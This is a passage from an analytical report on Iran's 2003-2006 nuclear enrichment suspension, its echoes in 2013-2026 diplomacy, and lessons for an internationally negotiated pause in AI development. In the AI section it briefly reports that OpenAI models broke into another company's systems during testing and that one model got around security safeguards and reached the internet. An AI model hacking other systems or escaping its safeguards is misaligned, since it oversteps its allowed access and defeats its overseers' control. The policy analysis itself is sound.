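| April 2006 | One 164-machine cascade running, two more being built | About 110 tonnes of UF6 since September 2005 | 3.6 per cent |
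| November 2007 | 2,952 machines in 18 cascades | About 266 tonnes of UF6 since March 2004 | 4.0 per cent measured, 4.8 declared |

The figure of 1,000 rotors for 2003 is an inference. Inspectors counted 1,274 rotors in October 2004, and Iran had assembled 135 of them since restarting assembly in June, according to the IAEA's report of November 2004. It had assembled about 120 more in the first two months of the suspension. Subtracting both leaves roughly 1,000, or somewhat fewer if the workshops kept assembling rotors between mid-January and March. The loopholes in the first suspension therefore let Iran add about a quarter to its stock of rotors, but it could not install any of them.

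Isfahan changed much more. It was a building site in the autumn of 2003 and a working, though unfinished, plant a year later. The plant uses fluorine to turn UF4 into UF6. According to the same report, workers had installed five of the fluorine unit's ten cells by October 2004, and only one was ready to run. Even so, Iran had made 3.5 tonnes of UF6 by 22 November, when the wider suspension began.

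The two sides quarrelled most over conversion, yet Iran was never short of the UF6 gas that conversion produces. It fed about 1,240 kilograms of UF6 into the commercial plant at Natanz between February and November 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007). By then it had made more than 200 times that amount. The 3.5 tonnes from 2004 were almost three times what the plant received in those months, and Iran also had about a tonne of UF6 that it had imported in 1991.

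The halt could still have caused some delay by keeping engineers from fixing the Isfahan plant's problem with impure gas. But Isfahan restarted six months before the centrifuges did, which gave the engineers time to work on it.

The halt does not seem to have driven staff away. On the day of the restart, a reporter whose account appeared in Dawn met young, highly qualified technicians who had been frustrated for almost nine months. One engineer said he had not believed the work would start again. The equipment at Natanz needed more attention. Staff there had removed valves from the pilot plant and cleaned off corrosion, according to a briefing in Annan's letter.

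### From the first cascade to 3,000 machines

Iran resumed enrichment quickly. In February 2006 it fed gas into a single centrifuge, then into cascades of 10 and 20. It completed a 164-machine cascade in March and on 13 April, three months after inspectors watched the seals come off, declared that it had reached 3.6 per cent enrichment. According to the IAEA's April report, samples taken five days after the declaration tended to confirm that figure.

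Running the machines steadily was harder. A senior UN official quoted in Dawn's *Iran begins fresh enrichment phase* said a few of the 164 centrifuges had crashed since April. A Western intelligence source said Iran had stopped feeding gas into the cascade for a time because of technical faults. IAEA (2006) describes how, over the summer, the smaller cascades mostly spun without gas, and Iran fed gas into single machines for short periods.

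Iran fed about 34 kilograms of gas into its centrifuges from mid-August to early November, according to *Latest IAEA Report on Iran* (Albright and Shire, 2006), and about 66 kilograms over the next three and a half months (IAEA, 2007). These were laboratory quantities, whereas Isfahan was producing gas by the tonne over the same months.

The Arms Control Association reported that Iran had announced it would install 3,000 centrifuges in the commercial plant by March 2007. It had 2,952 there on 3 November that year, about seven months late. The association judged that this many centrifuges, running efficiently and continuously, could make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon within a year.

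The centrifuges were not running efficiently. The IAEA found that the plant was taking in less gas than it was designed to handle. All the gas fed in since February contained only about 6 kilograms of uranium-235, some of which would have been lost in the waste, compared with the 25 kilograms the agency uses as its benchmark for a bomb.

### Rouhani's version

Rouhani made several claims about these years in his speech to the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, and what they mean depends on when he gave it. The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*, a set of excerpts published by the United States Institute of Peace, dates the speech to mid-2005. Kane dates it to October or November 2004, which is almost certainly right, because Rouhani closed by saying it was time to pray and break the fast. Ramadan ran from mid-October to mid-November in 2004, and in 2005 it began after a journal had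 printed the speech. Rouhani was therefore speaking just before the Paris Agreement and describing the first, narrower suspension.

Rouhani's best-known claim is that Iran agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems. This is hard to believe for centrifuges. Iran was still finishing its first full cascade in October 2003, so it had very little experience running one. Iran later told the IAEA that it had struggled through most of the 1990s to make reliable machines of this type, and the crashes of 2006 suggest that it was still struggling. He also told the council that Iran had not yet fully developed its fuel-cycle capability and that this was its "main problem".

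Rouhani's claim that Iran suspended only what already worked makes more sense as a description of what Iran kept going. In 2003 Isfahan was the plant with the most work left to do, and ElBaradei's definition of the suspension did not cover it. But within weeks of the speech Iran agreed in Paris to shut Isfahan too, while the plant still had faults, so if Rouhani had such a rule, he did not follow it then.

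He also said that "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work in Isfahan". The timing is right, though "complete" slightly overstates the progress. It is less clear how much the calm contributed. Iran had been building the plant since the late 1990s, and Jenkins recalls that it was due to start operating during 2004 in any case. The talks supplied no equipment or expertise. At most they kept sanctions or an attack from interrupting the work, and nobody can show that either was coming.

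Rouhani's centrifuge numbers do not match the inspectors' counts very well. According to Kane, he said that Iran had about 150 centrifuges when the talks began and now had about 500 "ready and operational", which it could raise to 1,000. The figure of 150 is close to the 164 machines in the pilot cascade, but the 500 has no obvious counterpart. Inspectors found no centrifuges running in October 2004 and no new ones installed, so "operational" was wrong. They did find 1,274 assembled rotors, but a rotor is only one part of a centrifuge.

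He may have meant the number of complete machines that Iran could have assembled from good parts. Many of the components Iran had bought abroad were of poor quality, and it met with the suppliers about this in the late 1990s. On that reading, both 500 and 1,000 are plausible. But the growth from 150 to 500 is still misleading, because 150 is the number of machines installed and 500 is the number in storage. Iran probably already had most of the rotors when the talks started.

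One of his predictions was very accurate. He told the council that Iran could have uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent within a few months of ending the suspension, and it took three months.

Rouhani had good reason to make the suspension look productive. One member of the council asked him whether Iran had lied, and another thought the whole programme should have stayed secret. He published the speech a year later, in September 2005, in *Rahbord*, a journal he edited, after he had lost his post. Kane suggests that publication was part of a quarrel between the pragmatists around Rouhani and Ahmadinejad's hardliners. Accused of giving away the programme, Rouhani had reason to stress how far it advanced while he was in charge. The inspectors' figures are a safer guide, and they show large progress at Isfahan, a modest increase in rotors and no progress in running cascades.

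### Whether Europe was deceived

Kane concludes that the speech reinforces the "more cynical view" that Iran negotiated simply to gain time, using the talks as cover while its engineers solved their problems. Much of the speech supports this. Rouhani said that even fruitless talks would delay the Security Council, perhaps by a year, and give Iran time to work on the technology. He argued that if Iran completed the fuel cycle, other countries would have to accept it, as they had accepted Brazil's. He saw "no immediate benefit" in the trade and investment Europe was offering.

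But he also wanted time for other things. Officials had spent 2003 and 2004 preparing ministries for possible sanctions, with poor results, and Rouhani admitted that Iran could not change its whole economy in six months. He also said that Iranian shares fell whenever the IAEA passed a harsh resolution. He told the council that a political agreement under which Iran could run its fuel cycle would be "very desirable", and that both sides might accept less than they wanted. Kane's "simply" is therefore too strong. Rouhani wanted the delay whether or not the talks succeeded, but he still thought an agreement was possible.

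Jenkins argues that none of this was trickery, because ElBaradei's narrow definition of enrichment allowed the work. He writes that even in August 2005 the three governments thought Iran had gone back on its bargains but did not consider it dishonest, because Rouhani had never promised to suspend indefinitely.

Kane mostly describes what Iran hoped to get from the talks, while Jenkins mostly describes whether it kept to the terms. Iran could have been stalling and still have kept every promise it made. The Europeans were not deceived about Isfahan, because they knew what was going on there. Inspectors had been checking the plant's design since 2000, Iran announced its tests in writing, and the IAEA reported the results to the Board.

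Jenkins's defence has weak points. He says that Iran continued to test centrifuges while honouring ElBaradei's definition, yet his summary of that definition lists testing among the activities to be suspended. He may have been thinking of mechanical tests on single rotors. Iran also broke its November 2003 promise not to make feed material, though it did so openly.

The stronger evidence that Iran deceived the Europeans is that it left its P-2 centrifuge designs out of a declaration that was supposed to be complete. Rouhani conceded to the council that the omission had been "a serious blow". So Iran did mislead the Europeans about its past, but they knew about its work at Isfahan and had failed to prevent it. The Europeans were buying time too. Iran enriched nothing at Natanz for 27 months, which was what they most wanted from the arrangement.

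### Iran without a pause

The simplest estimate of what Iran would have built without the halt comes from its own plans. According to the IAEA's report of June 2003, Iran expected in February 2003 to have about 1,000 centrifuges in the pilot plant by the end of the year, and it later said the commercial plant would start receiving machines in early 2005. The commercial plant started taking in gas in about February 2007, a delay of roughly two years, which is close to the length of the halt.

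But the plan was unrealistic. In October 2003 Iran was still finishing its first 164 machines and had less than three months to install more than 800 others. In November 2004 the commercial plant was still officially due to receive centrifuges in early 2005, even though this depended on tests that Iran had stopped a year before. The official timetable is therefore a poor basis for measuring how much the pause delayed the programme.

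Iran's pace after the restart gives another estimate of how far it would have got without the suspension. It went from one machine in February 2006 to 2,952 in November 2007, 21 months later. At the same pace from November 2003, it would have had about 3,000 by August 2005. That estimate is probably too high, because in 2006 its engineers started with more than 1,200 rotors and an underground hall that builders had kept working on during the suspension. Iran had some of that head start because the first suspension was narrow in scope.

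How much time Iran lost depends on what was limiting its programme. If the main limit was learning to run cascades, Iran lost most of the 27 months, because that takes practice with running machines. If it was making enough good rotors, the loss was closer to 16 months. The low feed rates of 2007 suggest the first, although badly made rotors would also explain the crashes. An estimate of one and a half to two years seems reasonable, but it is very uncertain.

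The suspension mattered because it delayed Iran's next 3,000 centrifuges. Iran gave up little enriched uranium by suspending. The Arms Control Association cites an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that a single 164-centrifuge cascade would need more than a dozen years to make enough material for one weapon. The American institute quoted in 2005 had estimated six to nine years. At those rates, running only that cascade for 27 months would have produced from less than a fifth to a little over a third of the material for one weapon.

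These estimates cover only the work that inspectors could see. In April 2006 newspapers reported that Iranian officials had spoken of research and tests on the P-2, and in November 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it had mechanically tested a new generation of centrifuge without uranium. It is unclear when that work began. Iran may have continued designing centrifuges during the suspension, and a new design developed in those months would have made up for some of the delay.

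The estimates also assume that everything else would have stayed the same, which is their weakest assumption. Without a deal in October 2003, the United States would have pressed the Board to refer Iran in November, with a stronger case than before. Rouhani said that Iran would have suspended parts of its programme anyway, in which case the European deal caused only some of the delay. Or Iran might have responded as it did in 2006, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol the day after the Board voted and declared its first enriched uranium from Natanz within ten weeks. In 2003 Iran had fewer rotors and no gas of its own from Isfahan, and an American army had just taken Baghdad. These conditions could have made Iran's leaders more cautious, or more determined to hurry.

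## The suspension as a precedent in later nuclear talks, 2006 to 2026

Iranian politicians kept arguing about the suspension long after it ended, because it was their best evidence of what Iran could get by stopping enrichment. Rouhani made his case to foreign readers in a *Time* magazine article in May 2006, three months after the referral. He proposed a cap on the level of enrichment and a continuous presence of inspectors, much as his team had in March 2005. The article read as a polite criticism of his successors, who had just announced their first enriched uranium and were now dealing with the Security Council.

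His colleague Mousavian fared worse. The authorities arrested him in 2007 on suspicion of espionage. The judiciary cleared him of spying, but Ahmadinejad's government rejected the verdict. It is unclear how much the arrest had to do with the suspension, but it probably discouraged other officials from proposing another one.

### The 2013 campaign

During Rouhani's 2013 presidential campaign, a state television interviewer suggested on 27 May that he had halted the nuclear programme. Rouhani called this a lie and said his team had completed the programme. The inspectors' figures support him on Isfahan but not on centrifuges. He argued more convincingly about the economic cost of what came next, saying it was good for centrifuges to turn as long as people's livelihoods did too.

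Saeed Jalili, who had run the talks since 2007, was also a candidate and campaigned on resistance to Western pressure. In the debate of 7 June, Khamenei's own foreign policy adviser, Ali Akbar Velayati, unexpectedly attacked him, saying that his talks had not moved forward a single step while the sanctions remained. Rouhani won in the first round with just over half the vote. Voters had many other reasons to choose him, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the suspension.

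This defence helped Rouhani at home but was awkward abroad. At the UN General Assembly that October, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, quoted Rouhani's old remark about finishing Isfahan in a calm environment as proof that he used diplomacy as a smokescreen.

In a speech on 3 November 2013, Khamenei said the suspension had put Iran two years behind but had been useful because it taught Iranians to expect no cooperation from the West in return. If Iran had refused, he added, some people would still be claiming that a small retreat would have solved everything. His claim that Iran got no cooperation is an exaggeration, since the arrangement kept Iran out of the Security Council for more than two years and helped to open its WTO application. But Iran lost that protection from the Council within weeks of restarting work at Natanz, and opening the application only began a long negotiation.

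Three weeks after the speech, Iran and six powers signed an interim deal that capped enrichment at 5 per cent instead of stopping it. The full agreement of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), also let Iran enrich uranium up to 3.67 per cent. Western governments had given up the demand over which the Paris talks had failed. Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

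### A halt imposed by bombing

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Israel also destroyed the conversion plant. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) concluded that the strikes had halted enrichment but that key materials and technologies survived. In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran had not tried since the strikes to rebuild its ability to enrich.

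Diplomats in 2026 were therefore negotiating the length of a halt in enrichment that had already begun. Iran was temporarily unable to enrich uranium, so it would give up much less in the first years of any suspension than it did under the 2004 Paris agreement, when it stopped work it could have resumed immediately.

The other big change since 2004 was the size of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. When Iran signed the Paris Agreement that year, it had almost none, so a halt to enrichment dealt with most of the danger from its declared plants. By 13 June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures cited in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026). That material contains more than ten times the amount of uranium-235 that the agency uses as its benchmark for one bomb.

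Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes little further work. By 60 per cent, operators have removed about 988 of every 1,000 atoms they started with, and they need to remove only about 4 more to reach 90 per cent. A small hidden plant could do that. So even a perfectly observed suspension on the Paris model would leave most of the problem in place, because the uranium already enriched to 60 per cent would remain in storage.

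### The offer of 26 February

Iran made an offer in Geneva two days before the war began. According to officials who described it to the Arms Control Association, Iran would pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to fuel planned research reactors. It would not accumulate enriched gas and would accept broad IAEA oversight. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) also reported an Iranian suggestion to enrich to only 1.5 per cent. The American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites and hand over its uranium, on terms that would never expire.

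This repeated the argument of 2005 in many ways. Iran's offer of March that year also provided for a heavy presence of inspectors and no stock of enriched gas, and the Europeans' counter-offer also excluded enrichment for as long as they liked. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered free fuel for Iran's research reactors and said the Iranians had called it "an assault on our dignity", much as Iran had called incentives to give up its nuclear rights "demeaning" in August 2005.

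Iran's new offer was looser on enrichment than the old one. Iran wanted to enrich to 20 per cent, with up to 30 cascades of a far better centrifuge than the machines of 2005. Davenport thought this too permissive to prevent a bomb programme, but also an opening bid that the Americans should have tested. Her criticism of Witkoff is persuasive on the details. For example, he wrongly believed that Iran was enriching uranium at its Tehran research reactor. But a better negotiator may not have changed the outcome, since she also judges that Trump had probably already decided on war.

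The Omani mediator announced "substantial progress", and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

### Five years or twenty

The first ceasefire began on 8 April, and Vice President JD Vance led an American team to Islamabad a few days later. His team asked Iran to stop enriching for 20 years, and Iran offered five. *The New York Times* reported these figures first. *Pakistani delegation meets in Tehran hoping for more U.S.-Iran talks* (Magdy, Metz and colleagues, 2026) then reported the same figures, citing a regional official and a person briefed on the talks. All the sources were anonymous, but Trump's public comments fit what they said.

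The American position was also unsettled. On 14 April Trump said he did not like the 20-year limit, because he did not want Iran "to feel like they have a win" (Davenport 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*). A month later he told reporters that "twenty years is enough", provided it was "a real 20 years" (Davenport and Rostampour 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). By 14 June he was suggesting 15 years. Iranian officials said they would suspend enrichment, but not for 20 years.

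Trump had some reason to worry about giving Iran a win, because any fixed term, however long, implies that Iran may enrich when it ends. The Europeans' offer of August 2005 had avoided this by setting no end date. A 15-year halt would be far longer than anything Iran accepted in Paris, where Rouhani spoke of "a few months", but agreeing to it would concede the old point of principle that Iran may enrich.

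Iran also moved a long way, from a suspension of months to one of five years. The bombing explains some of that change, since a country without working plants loses little by waiting. The later years would be harder for Iran, because it could have rebuilt by then, and the two sides disagreed about those years.

### What the two presidents signed

The signed text contains none of these numbers. On 17 June, Trump signed the Islamabad memorandum of understanding in Versailles, and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) and Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) give nearly identical versions of its 14 paragraphs, only a few of which concern the nuclear programme.

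| | Paris Agreement, signed 2004 | Islamabad memorandum, signed 2026 | Press reports and public remarks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Iran stops | All enrichment-related work, in four listed groups | No activity by name; Iran keeps the "current status quo" | Enrichment |
| For how long | "While negotiations proceed" | Until a final deal, with 60 days to reach it | US: 15 years, 20 years or for ever; Iran: five years |
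| Iran's claimed right | General NPT rights; suspension "not a legal obligation" | No mention; the sides will "discuss the issue of enrichment" | Iran insists on enriching later |
| Verification | IAEA checks, in practice with seals, cameras and monthly visits | IAEA supervises dilution of the stock; the sides set up a monitoring body | Iran leaves access to bombed sites for the final deal |
| What Iran gets | Trade talks and help with the WTO; more after a second agreement | End of the blockade, oil waivers and frozen funds; end of sanctions in the final deal | Free reactor fuel, in the February talks |

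In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Acton (2026) compared the memorandum with the two European agreements. He argued that the 2003 deal collapsed because the parties had not settled what counted as enrichment, and the 2004 deal because they had not settled what "objective guarantees" meant. He expected the term "status quo" to cause the same trouble. Iran might, for instance, dig out uranium buried by the bombing and call the work environmental protection.

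Acton is right about the wording, but vagueness explains less of the failure in 2005 than he suggests. The Europeans and Iran understood each other's positions on enrichment well enough by January that year, and a clearer text would not have made either side give way. It would more likely have prevented the agreement, and with it the eight months of full suspension that followed. Acton's model is the JCPOA, which sets out limits, inspections and rewards in 159 pages. Its negotiators could be precise because they had already agreed that Iran would enrich, and that precision did not stop Trump from leaving the deal.

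An unnamed American official said people should not "read too much into the language", because the understandings between the two sides mattered more. The evidence from 2003 is mixed. The Europeans kept their unwritten promise to resist a referral, but they and Iran later disagreed about whether Iran had made an unwritten promise to dismantle its plants.

The memorandum repeats a weakness in how the Paris text handled duration. The 60 days apply to the negotiations, and the two sides can extend them by mutual consent, but the promise to keep the status quo runs "pending the final Deal". The presidents did not say what happens to that promise if the 60 days run out with neither a deal nor an extension. Iran could argue that the promise has lapsed, and the United States could argue that it continues.

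They also left out any statement about rights. Iran lost the general recognition of its rights that it had in Paris, but it did not have to call its restraint voluntary. The phrase about discussing enrichment and Iran's "nuclear needs" probably suits Tehran, whose spokesman said in April that Iran must be able to continue enrichment "based on its needs". The United States also committed to ending the Security Council's resolutions on Iran as part of the final deal. Western governments say those resolutions oblige Iran to suspend enrichment, so Washington was offering to give up a legal basis for demanding suspension that the Europeans did not have in 2004.

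The memorandum differs most clearly from the Paris Agreement in who had to act first. In 2004, Iran suspended enrichment and then waited for rewards that mostly never came. Under the memorandum, the United States had to immediately start lifting its naval blockade and issue waivers for Iranian oil. Talks on the nuclear paragraphs would begin only once both sides had started carrying out these and other steps, including the ceasefire and Iran's arrangements for shipping. One would expect a government that shared Khamenei's view of 2003 to 2005 to want this order, though Iran also had more to bargain with this time because it had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passed in peacetime.

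### A freeze without a baseline

Verification in 2026 was much weaker than after the 2004 Paris Agreement, because inspectors had no baseline inventory to check against. Iran had shut them out of the bombed sites after the June 2025 war, in breach of its Safeguards Agreement, although they could still visit some other sites, including the Tehran reactor. A promise to maintain the status quo therefore kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

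After talks in Lucerne on 21 and 22 June, Vance said that inspections would be discussed within days. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, replied that there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities" (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had warned in April that a deal without inspectors would be "an illusion of an agreement".

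His report of 13 November shows the difficulty. Inspectors believe that Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, where it began digging a storage tunnel in 2004. They noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance but could not go in to check whether anything had been moved. They were also still asking for the design of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025. They were due to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked and do not know whether it survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

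### After the 60 days

The ceasefire broke down within two weeks of the announcement. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back, but the two delegations still met in Doha on 30 June. The 17 August deadline passed without a deal. Earlier that month, Nephew noted in *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* (2026) that Iran would not reopen the strait until Washington returned to the memorandum by lifting the blockade and its oil sanctions.

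In September the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council, and Iran put forward a plan at the UN with seven conditions for reopening the strait and starting nuclear talks. The Americans accepted some of the conditions, but Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian security official, called their answer "INADEQUATE" on 11 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026). Qatari mediators then held several days of talks with the Iranians that produced altered proposals but no breakthrough, as Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported on 2 November.

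Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, relayed a claim by the broadcaster Al Arabiya that Qatar and Pakistan were proposing a compromise that would cap enrichment at 3.67 per cent, the JCPOA limit. The claim rested on unnamed sources and soon looked optimistic. In RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, Rezaei repeated that the uranium would stay in Iran. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities.

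Like the Europeans in early 2005, Trump gains from delay as long as Iran is not enriching. But the Europeans had inspectors to tell them that the centrifuges were idle, and they were not paying for a blockade. In early December the strait was still closed. An Iranian naval commander put traffic at five or six ships a day, compared with more than 3,600 a month (about 120 a day) before the war.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that the June memorandum was still an "available basis" for talks (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). In an interview reported the next day, he said that Iran did not trust the United States. Washington could earn that trust, he said, by meeting the seven demands, or it could take confidence-building measures that would let the two sides begin technical discussions (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves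 negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). The Paris Agreement had used the term "confidence building measure" for Iran's own suspension.

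## What the case suggests for a negotiated pause in AI development

People who want governments to pause AI development have begun to draft terms. Three recent papers are detailed enough to compare with the Iranian agreements: a draft treaty from November 2025, a July 2026 study of how such a treaty should end, and a November 2026 economic model of how long one could last. All three draw on precedents from arms control. The comparisons with Iran's suspension below are inferences from the record of 2003 to 2006, not findings of those papers.

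### A draft treaty and the problem of ending it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council.

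The draft's main limit applies to training, in which a developer produces a model by running huge numbers of calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialised chips. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train.

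The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They include the ban because better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so a fixed limit on training would permit increasingly capable models. They also admit the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

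Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses when to lift the limits, which most proposals pass over. Finke reviewed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none set out criteria for ending the agreement altogether. They mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave before the goal has been met. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

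### How long a pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival countries would keep to a pause if either could cheat. Gan wanted a way to test plans such as one by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035.

In the main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes.

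If both countries stop, their models stay as they are but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader's visible advantage would be the same throughout, but after two years the leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

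Gan then gives each outcome a value for each country. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5, cheating without a response from the other side 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the result is a race. A country that cheats therefore gets either 3.2 or 1.0, and once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, cheating is worth no more on average than keeping the pause.

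As the time available to discover cheating shrinks, the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the chance of discovery at 32 per cent. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is how much more each values a pause than a race. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the pause is worth keeping as long as a cheat would need at least 6.89 months to catch up. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

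The date depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the pause ends at month 10.9. If both countries also do the same safety research and let each other verify it, the pause ends at month 25.5, because it becomes more valuable to them. If the two countries had equal computing power but one was still six months behind, they could not sustain a pause at the assumed cost. Gan warns against reading these dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

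A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds as Gan's model assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68 per cent of the time. A government that feared even one undetected violation would want far better monitoring.

The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated for a full 36 months would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, about three and a half months after restarting. If being first to build such AI is what matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. These objections don't undermine Gan's more general point that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, each side gets less warning as the pause goes on.

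### What companies and governments have accepted

Several companies have paused some of their own work without an agreement with anyone else. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports two such cases. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026 after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to review what had gone wrong, but such a review would not confirm that training had stopped.

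Two longer delays followed. In September, OpenAI put off training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not start pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model until at least January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The difference probably reflects how long a company thinks it can wait while its competitors carry on.

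Many people inside the industry have said they need a joint arrangement. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. According to the statement, every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

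They did not endorse a halt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, joint testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full pause.

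As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any government accepting a pause. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, and his adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Two recent agreements between the United States and China do not require a halt to any AI development. In September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

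### The terms side by side

| | Iran, 2003 to 2006 | Scher and colleagues' draft | Finke's plan | Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Running centrifuges; later also parts and conversion | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Training above an agreed limit | Work that makes models more capable |
| What continues | Construction at Natanz and Arak | Use of existing models; small training runs; chip production | Improvements in algorithms and data | Safety research; growth in computing power |
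| Who checks | IAEA | Coalition inspectors, with separate American and Chinese checks | Left to other proposals | A system that both countries pay for |
| What ends it | Paris text: "while negotiations proceed" | Strong evidence that development is safe | Five years, or agreed safety conditions | A fixed term, 36 months in the main example |
| What follows a breach | Possible referral for earlier failures | Sanctions, then efforts to disrupt the project | Mostly damage to reputation | The other country restarts |

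Iran and the three European governments spent much of 2004 arguing over what "enrichment" covered, because ElBaradei's first definition left out centrifuge parts and conversion. Parties to an AI pause could have the same dispute over "training". A company that has stopped pre-training can still improve an existing model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. It can also let the model reason for longer before answering, or use it to look for better algorithms. Each of these might produce a more capable system, and the company could plausibly deny that some of them count as training. Finke accepts that a cap on training alone would not pause AI development.

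The Paris drafters listed the forbidden activities, and within a week Iran was claiming an exception for research, which the list did not mention. Scher and colleagues suggest a safer approach for the medium-sized training runs that their draft allows. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, such as those on an agreed list, so any new method would be forbidden until approved. Such a rule would have settled the argument over Iran's 20 sets of centrifuge components in advance. But it would also delay much harmless work, and the approving body would need to keep up with a field that changes much faster than centrifuge design.

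The timing of a pause also affects what it has to cover. In 2004, a halt to enrichment dealt with most of the danger from Iran's declared plants, but by 2025 it would have left a large stockpile untouched. A late pause on AI training, however strict, could likewise leave the most dangerous models running. Scher and colleagues argue, without mentioning Iran, that once developers have trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, governments have to control how people use it as well as stop new training, which requires more intrusive checks.

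### Twenty-one months of chips

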